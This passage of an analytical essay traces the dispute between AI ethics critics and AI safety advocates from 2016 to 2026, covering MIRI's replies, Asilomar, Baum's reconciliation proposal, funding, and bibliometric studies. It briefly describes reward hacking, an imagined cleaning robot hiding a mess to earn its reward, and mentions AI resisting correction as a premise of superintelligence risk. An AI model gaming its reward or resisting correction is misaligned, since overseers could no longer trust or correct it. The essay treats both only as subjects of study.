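Graves called the fear of distraction "misplaced" and gave two reasons. The first was that concern about one danger would probably lead people to notice related ones. This is the most direct answer anyone at MIRI gave to the distraction argument, but Graves offered no evidence for it, such as a case in which concern about superintelligence had brought attention to biased software, and he did not explain how it would. A reporter who starts covering AI because of killer robots could plausibly go on to write about software used in courts, but an editor who has just run a story on AI could also plausibly turn down the next one.

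His second reason was that the long-term problems seem harder and so need an earlier start. If they turn out to be easy, "we lose very little by starting early", and if they are hard, starting late could do great harm. This argument is strong if little is lost by starting early, but Crawford and Cegłowski believed that doing so took attention away from present victims. The second reason therefore depends on the first, which lacks evidence.

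On surveillance, Graves wrote that the demand for data "seems unrelated to AI alignment", the work of making an AI system's goals match what people want. He agreed that developers should prioritize getting data ethically, and asked why believing in smarter-than-human AI would change anyone's view of how to do so. That is a reasonable reply for a research group like MIRI, but a weaker one for a company that collects data and also believes it is building the most important technology in history, which was the case Cegłowski had in mind. Graves closed with five propositions and said that if he stopped believing any of them, he would be much more sympathetic to Cegłowski. They include the independence of goals from intelligence, and a feedback loop of self-improvement with doubling times closer to weeks than to years. All five bear on whether superintelligence would be dangerous, so a person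 could accept them all and still think Cegłowski was right about who controls the data.

### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

Other safety advocates looked for work that both sides could support. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), by researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, was the most influential attempt. It came out in June, too early to be a reply to Crawford, but it conceded a good deal to critics of speculation. The paper argued that one "need not invoke these extreme scenarios" about superintelligence to study how AI goes wrong, and that doing so could lead to imprecise debate. It concentrated on accidents, in which a designer had some objective in mind and the system produced "harmful and unexpected results".

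They illustrated five kinds of accident with an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

- It knocks over a vase because its goal mentions only the cleaning (negative side effects).
- It covers up a mess because its reward depends on seeing no mess (reward hacking).
- It throws away someone's belongings because it cannot keep asking what to keep (scalable oversight).
- It tries putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet (safe exploration).
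- It uses methods in an office that it learned on a factory floor (distributional shift).

The paper mentions fairness twice. In the introduction, Amodei and colleagues "strongly support" work on fairness, privacy, security, economics and policy, but set these topics aside to discuss accidents. Near the end, they list fairness among related problems and ask how to make sure machine-learning systems don't discriminate. They write that research on these topics has "both urgency and great promise" and probably overlaps with their own.

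Dario Amodei said more about the overlap in a podcast with Conn and Seth Baum, who researches global catastrophic risks. The institute published it as *Transcript: Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Conn, 2016). Amodei had worked on speech recognition and seen programs trained on unaccented American speakers do terribly on accented speech. His concern about unpredictable failures grew at Google, after the gorilla incident that Crawford and Calo would cite that October. Amodei considered the incident a safety failure, caused by a faulty classifier and faulty training data. A year later, he still held that the most valuable safety research also helps with present problems, according to *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017).

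This is the best evidence from the period that the two kinds of work could share methods. A face-recognition program that fails on dark-skinned people because it was trained on too few of their faces is a fairly clear case of distributional shift. But an accident is defined by what the designer intended, and many of the harms Crawford described were not accidents in that sense. Chicago's police department meant to share its scores with the sheriff. A lender that gives poor applicants no explanation may be satisfied with its software. In the COMPAS dispute, judges and defendants had reason to want different things from the score, so no designer's objective could have satisfied everyone. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) later matched three of the five problems to real cases and looked for aspects of each that such frameworks do not adequately address.

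### The Asilomar principles

The Future of Life Institute sought agreement on a larger scale at a conference in Asilomar, California, in January 2017. Its staff compiled a long list of views on how to manage AI, reduced it to draft principles and surveyed the participants before the meeting. Small groups then rewrote the drafts, sometimes producing several competing versions. The institute kept the 23 principles that at least 90% of participants supported, according to its *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017).

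Only five of the principles in Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) come under "longer-term issues". They call for strict controls on self-improving systems and for superintelligence to serve all of humanity. The others cover many present concerns, including privacy, liberty, widely shared prosperity and human control. The list appeared seven months after Crawford's article and eight after ProPublica's study of COMPAS, but it does not contain the words "bias" or "discrimination". Its principle on "human values" mentions dignity, rights and cultural diversity, which could cover discrimination.

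Under the principle closest to the COMPAS case, an autonomous system involved in judicial decisions should provide an explanation that "a competent human authority" can audit. That would have been an improvement for defendants such as Eric Loomis, but the explanation goes to an auditor, and the defendant gets no right to contest the score. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard found the principles on transparency "much too narrow" for a different reason. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* (2017), he worried that much of what advanced AI does will be too subtle for the public to notice.

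Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed the principles but disliked the one against assuming upper limits on AI's abilities, because it seemed to him to imply that superintelligence was an immediate danger. He called that "a distraction" from job losses and from terrorists who might use AI to kill. Yoshua Bengio, who also signed, expected people to misuse AI more in a violent and unequal society, so he considered making AI benefit everyone "very central to the safety question". His argument is more specific than Graves's because it gives people worried mainly about catastrophe a reason to care about inequality. Equality still matters in his argument partly as a means of preventing misuse.

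### Baum's presentists and futurists

The most systematic attempt to end the dispute was Baum's (2018) *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*. Baum called people who wanted to focus on existing and near-term AI "presentists" and those who wanted to focus on radically transformative future AI "futurists". He quoted the opening of Crawford's article as representative of the presentists.

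Baum identified two motives among the futurists. Some wanted to build general AI for its own sake, as the field's founders had. Others reasoned from ethics that if all lives count equally, future lives count too, and there could be far more of them than there are people alive now. On that view, even a small chance of human extinction outweighs almost any present problem. Baum found it ironic that the principle of equality behind opposition to racism could lead futurists to neglect racism.

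Baum attributed presentism mainly to the habits of science and engineering. AI researchers preferred systems they could test, and they feared for their reputations after earlier predictions of human-level AI had failed. This explanation fits Andrew Ng, then at Baidu, who had compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. It doesn't fit Crawford, whose work on policing, employment and surveillance began with what institutions do to people. AI mattered to her because those institutions had started to use it, whereas Baum thought that presentists began with an interest in a type of AI and then turned to its effects on society.

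Baum proposed replacing the division between presentists and futurists with one between "societalists", who want AI to benefit society, and "intellectualists", who pursue it for its scientific interest. Presentists and futurists in the first group could work together in three ways. They could persuade more AI researchers to care about social effects, a norm Baum expected to last until today's long-term AI became near-term. They could do technical research that is useful at any time (his example was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*). They could also support policies that help in both cases, such as bringing more AI experts into government. Baum often recommended emphasizing near-term issues because researchers and officials already cared about them.

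This would give Crawford some of what she wanted, because more researchers would study discrimination and treat it as their responsibility. Her complaint about power is harder to address, because each of Baum's measures works through people who already have influence over AI. Researchers acquire better norms, choose better problems and advise the government, but defendants, job applicants and residents of heavily policed neighborhoods get no new way to object. One policy he mentions would require developers to "choose the AI design that is more beneficial to society", but he does not say who would judge the benefit, which was the question in dispute in Broward County.

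Baum also rewrote Crawford's opening to show what a reconciled version might look like. In his version, the distraction is "intellectual triumphalism" about AI, and existential risk joins the list of serious issues. He kept her line about inequality at work, at home and in the courts but dropped her next sentence, on sexism and racism. The passage he chose to rewrite did not include her remark about affluent white men. Baum could fairly answer that he was looking for projects both sides would join, and that nothing in his proposal prevents them from giving the affected people a say. But Scherer had gone further in his short post by asking for different people to do the research, and Crawford and Calo went further still by proposing to consult the residents of Chicago's policed neighborhoods.

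## Who is speaking, what was diverted and how far off the danger was

### Privilege and blind spots

On 23 June 2016, three days before Crawford's article, Bloomberg published *Artificial Intelligence Has a 'Sea of Dudes' Problem* by Jack Clark, a reporter who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. It was the source of the NIPS figure that Scherer cited, which came from the organizers: women made up only 13.7% of attendees in 2015. GenderAvenger's *#GoodRead*, which quotes the article, gives a comparison: 17% of computer science graduates were women, down from a peak of 37%. The headline's phrase came from Margaret Mitchell, then a researcher at Microsoft. She estimated that in five years she had worked with hundreds of men and about ten women, according to Metz (2021), in *Who Is Making Sure the A.I. Machines Aren't Racist?*

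The Bloomberg figure is good evidence that a narrow group was building AI, but it supports less of Crawford's argument than it seems to, because it is weak evidence of who feared AI. NIPS was a general machine-learning conference, and many of the people there agreed with Etzioni that superintelligence was remote.

Timnit Gebru, then a graduate student at Stanford, made a version of the criticism that fits this evidence. She pointed out the field's lack of diversity in 2015, according to Stanford HAI's *Timnit Gebru* (2022). Her best-known statement came after the 2016 NIPS conference in Barcelona, where she counted six black people besides herself among more than 5,500 attendees. In a Facebook post that Metz quotes, she wrote that she was worried not about machines taking over the world but about "groupthink, insularity and arrogance" among AI researchers, and about a technology that would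 help a few people and harm many because its makers had shut so many out. According to Fortune (2019), an AI Now report that year found that women made up 15% of AI research staff at Facebook and 10% at Google.

All this suggests that a narrow group will overlook problems its own members never meet, not that the people worried about superintelligence were wrong. One piece of evidence comes from 2017, when Deborah Raji, a 21-year-old black woman working at the start-up Clarifai, noticed that more than 80% of the faces in its training images were white, and that more than 70% of those were male. The company was also training a filter to recognize pornography. The pornographic examples included many black people, while the harmless ones, taken from stock-photo services, showed mostly white people, so the filter was learning to treat black people as pornographic. Metz reports that the mostly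 white men who had chosen the data had not noticed.

Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, found that a face-detection program could not detect her face until she put on a white mask. She then tested commercial services that guess a person's sex from a photograph. They were wrong for about 1% of lighter-skinned men, but Microsoft's service was wrong for about 21% of dark-skinned women and IBM's for about 35%. These are a few well-known cases, and nobody has counted the errors that white men caught. Still, Raji and Buolamwini found serious faults in products that others considered ready to sell.

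Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who had written a book on harmful algorithms, mixed the good inference with the bad one in "Know Thy Futurist", which Boston Review published in October 2017. She sorted futurists by whether they believed in a singularity and whether they were worried:

| | Not worried | Worried |
|---|---|---|
| Expect a singularity | Ray Kurzweil, people trying to live forever | Eliezer Yudkowsky, parts of effective altruism, Musk (with some doubt) |
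| Do not | Paid speakers who promote new technology | O'Neil and critics of biased algorithms |

O'Neil described her own group as mostly women, gay men and people of color, without money or much influence. Her best point was about the "I win" blind spot, her term for the belief that a system must be good if it works for oneself. But she attributed it to the optimists in the top left corner. She called the people who feared superintelligence "fundamentally sympathetic figures", though she thought they were much too simplistic about current problems. So her strongest criticism was of people Bostrom and MIRI also argued against.

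The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied within a week on his blog, Slate Star Codex, with *In Favor Of Futurism Being About The Future* (Alexander, 2017). He complained that O'Neil described everyone's class, race and sex but never argued about whether a singularity would happen. He was right about that. He was also right to object to her claim that an ordinary person would see no difference between a singularity and a world of unfair automated decisions, since in the bad version of the singularity that person would be dead. He compared the two kinds of worry about AI to climate research on hurricanes now and on flooded cities later, which nobody treats as opposed.

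Alexander's evidence that futurists already worked together was weaker. He wrote that everyone at Asilomar had signed principles calling for work on problems "like algorithmic bias", but the principles do not mention bias. He also cited a $500,000 gift to MIRI from Jed McCaleb, who founded a Bitcoin exchange. That gift connects cryptocurrency with superintelligence but has nothing to do with people misjudged by a court's software. He never dealt with the "I win" blind spot, which can distort what people work on even when all their beliefs about the future are true.

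The same exchange took place again in 2023, after more than 350 executives and researchers signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. In Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023), Rumman Chowdhury, who had led Twitter's AI ethics team, said it was unsurprising that such people were of a particular race, sex and income, because they did not often suffer from structural inequality. Geoffrey Hinton, who had signed, told the magazine he thought machines replacing people as the "apex intelligence" was a more serious threat than discrimination, though discrimination also needed urgent attention. Chowdhury may well have explained why Hinton's worry came more easily to some people. But extinction would also kill everyone who suffers from discrimination, so her explanation gives them no reason to ignore the risk.

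### Money, policy and public concern

To confirm that fear of superintelligence was a distraction, one would need to find money, policy effort or public concern that would have gone to present harms if people had talked less about superintelligence.

The known grants do not show that fear of superintelligence diverted money from research on AI's present harms. Musk gave $10 million because he feared superintelligence, and nothing suggests he would otherwise have paid for research on biased software. In January 2017 the Knight Foundation, the Omidyar Network, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and others announced a $27 million fund for the ethics and governance of AI, nearly three times Musk's gift, with centers at MIT and Harvard leading the work. Money also kept coming after extinction became front-page news in the spring of 2023. The Ford Foundation had awarded Buolamwini's Algorithmic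 Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021, and in August 2023 it awarded $1.33 million over three. Perhaps the foundations would have given even more without Bostrom's warnings. Grant totals also don't capture young researchers' choices between the two subjects, where diversion may be most likely.

On policy, the White House report of October 2016 is fairly strong evidence against Crawford, at least for the United States at that time. In a passage MIRI reprinted, a committee of federal officials concluded that long-term worries about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". They reasoned that the right policies for the near and medium term were almost the same whether or not the worries were justified. They thought the government should deal with the security, privacy and safety problems it could already see, and pay for some research on longer-term ones. President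 Obama told Wired that he had directed his national security team to worry more about near-term dangers. MIRI still called the report "very promising" because it took the long-term risk seriously at all.

The record from 2023 is more mixed. Britain's AI Safety Summit that November held four roundtables on risk. Three dealt with misuse of the most advanced models, unpredictable jumps in their abilities and loss of control over them, and only one with their effects on society. The British government said existing processes were better suited to problems like bias. A critic would expect this if superintelligence were crowding out other subjects. But the executive order President Biden signed two days before the summit covered discrimination, privacy and job losses along with the dangers of advanced models.

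Researchers have run experiments only on public concern. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three experiments run between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in all, mostly American and some British. One group read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Later versions also asked how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

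The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not reliably lower concern about immediate harms, which people in every group considered more likely than catastrophe. In the first experiment, concern about AI's capacity for immediate harm rose by 0.18 points, the kind of spillover Matthew Graves had predicted in his reply to Cegłowski. But the effect shrank to 0.12 in the third experiment and was no longer significant once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they had run.

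One result went the other way. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, with a corrected p-value of 0.051, just missing the usual threshold for significance. If this result had held up, it would have been the first experimental evidence for the distraction argument. The third, larger experiment found a difference of 0.11 points in the opposite direction, which could easily be chance.

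This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people care less about bias, but much weaker evidence about 2016. The participants had already lived through a year of heavy coverage of both subjects, and reading five headlines once is not like reading them for years. Participants could also give both extinction and discrimination an eight, whereas editors and foundations have to divide limited space and money between them. The experiments tested only the general public, so they don't show what happened to the donors and programmers Crawford and Cegłowski were worried about.

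### What the White House expected and what happened

The 2016 report described a "broad chasm" between the AI of the day and general AI, and said private-sector experts agreed that general AI was at least decades away. Obama said it might take three decades, or five, or might never happen, and he expected a later generation to see it coming. The association whose fellows had answered Etzioni's survey told the White House that most AI researchers were skeptical about superintelligence.

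The report also listed the warning signs researchers expected, which are a better test than the dates. As MIRI quotes it, one sign was success at broader, less structured tasks, such as all the work of cleaning a house. Another was a single method that could do jobs that had previously needed several methods. The last was progress on hard technical problems, especially "transfer learning", in which a program applies what it learned from one task to new ones.

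By 2026 one kind of program, the large language model, had met the second and third of these signs. It learns from huge amounts of text and then takes on new tasks from written instructions. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, had OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna score more than 3,500 research papers on how far each engaged with a rival field. They then gave 163 of the papers to another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, which read them twice, devised 94 labels for their arguments and grouped these into 15 themes. They also used language models to write code, clean data and proofread. In 2016 a research assistant would have done the reading, and no program could have done all of these jobs. For written work, at least, this is also substantial progress toward the first sign.

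Ten years is too short to refute the fellows who answered "more than 25 years". But the signs that general AI might be approaching appeared within that time, and Obama had left it to his grandchildren's generation to notice them. The committee's argument that the same policies would do in either case holds only while general AI is far away, because then there is time to learn from smaller problems first.

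Crawford's reason for putting present harms first is enough only if the danger from superintelligence is remote, improbable or small. The danger is now much harder to call remote. That doesn't make it probable, because Bostrom's argument also requires machines to have bad goals and resist correction, and a model's ability to sort research papers doesn't establish either.

None of this weakens the evidence that software discriminates. By the summer of 2023 Detroit faced three lawsuits over wrongful arrests based on facial recognition, according to Rolling Stone India. Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, had been held for 11 hours over a carjacking after a false match. In May 2026 Rishi Bommasani and four colleagues reported racial bias in hiring tools that employers were using. Stanford HAI called their study the first large-scale one of its kind.

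The technology that brought general AI closer still had the old problem of bias. When researchers asked GPT-2, an early language model, to complete a sentence about what "the white man worked as", it produced a police officer, a judge, a prosecutor and the president. For "the Black man" it produced "a pimp for 15 years". Gebru, by then at Google, lost her job in 2020 in a dispute over a paper she was writing about such models. In 2016 Crawford had been talking about a machine in use in Florida's courts and Bostrom about an imaginary one, but their successors were increasingly talking about the same machines.

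### Two research communities

Two groups of researchers have tried to measure how separate "AI ethics" and "AI safety" are. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 6,442 papers on either subject from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They classified each paper by its keywords and each author by their papers, then looked at who wrote with whom. They report that 83.1% of collaborations were within one field, and call the division a "schism".

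The 83.1% figure seems to describe how specialists in one field avoid specialists in the other, leaving out people who had worked on both. Of the 4,564 authors in the network, all of whom had at least two papers, 27% had worked only on safety, 22% only on ethics and 51% on both. Roytburg and Miller's separate figures for safety authors (73.5%) and ethics authors (68.2%) combine to exactly 83.1% if one excludes every collaboration involving an author who had worked on both. The specialists do keep apart more than chance would explain. The claim that a tiny group holds the two fields together is less well supported, because the best-connected 5% of authors lay on 88.1% of the shortest routes between the fields, and the figure was still 86.4% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random.

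Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked at what papers say about the other side. They took 1,775 ethics papers from the two main conferences in that field and 1,780 safety papers from journals, conferences and 35 laboratories and individual researchers. The scores sorted them as follows:

| How the paper treats the other field | Papers |
|---|---|
| Hardly engages with it | 95.4% of the total |
| Sets its concerns alongside, without much discussion | 72 |
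| Tries to connect the two | 59 |
| Attacks it | 32 |

Only 1.5% of ethics papers attacked the other field, about four times the share of safety papers that did. Three quarters of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers never mentioned the other field.

However, a paper that doesn't discuss the tension isn't always avoiding it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a "deliberate refusal" to discuss the tension, but their scores only record that a paper does not discuss it. A paper on fair lending, for example, has no particular reason to bring up extinction. The scores are also somewhat rough. The researchers' scores agreed only moderately with the model's at first, and agreement improved after the researchers read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores. The collection also leaves out newspapers, blogs and social media, so it would not include Crawford's article,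 Cegłowski's talk or Alexander's post. This makes it more useful for studying the quarrel's effect on research than the quarrel itself. In research, the effect seems to have been mutual neglect, even on subjects both fields study, such as how to explain a model's decisions and how to learn what people value.

Neither collection can show that the separation began with Crawford, because one starts in 2020 and the ethics half of the other starts in 2018. The word "schism" also suggests that a single community once existed. The linguist Emily Bender objected in 2023 that this is ahistorical, and the origins of the two fields support her. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) traces the ethics side to work on algorithmic bias, critical theory and the social study of science, and the safety side to mid-century problems in control theory and a community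 concerned with existential risk. Bristow and colleagues also think that two camps are too few. People who agree about extinction disagree about open-source models, corporate power and whether intelligence can be measured, and many hold views from both camps.
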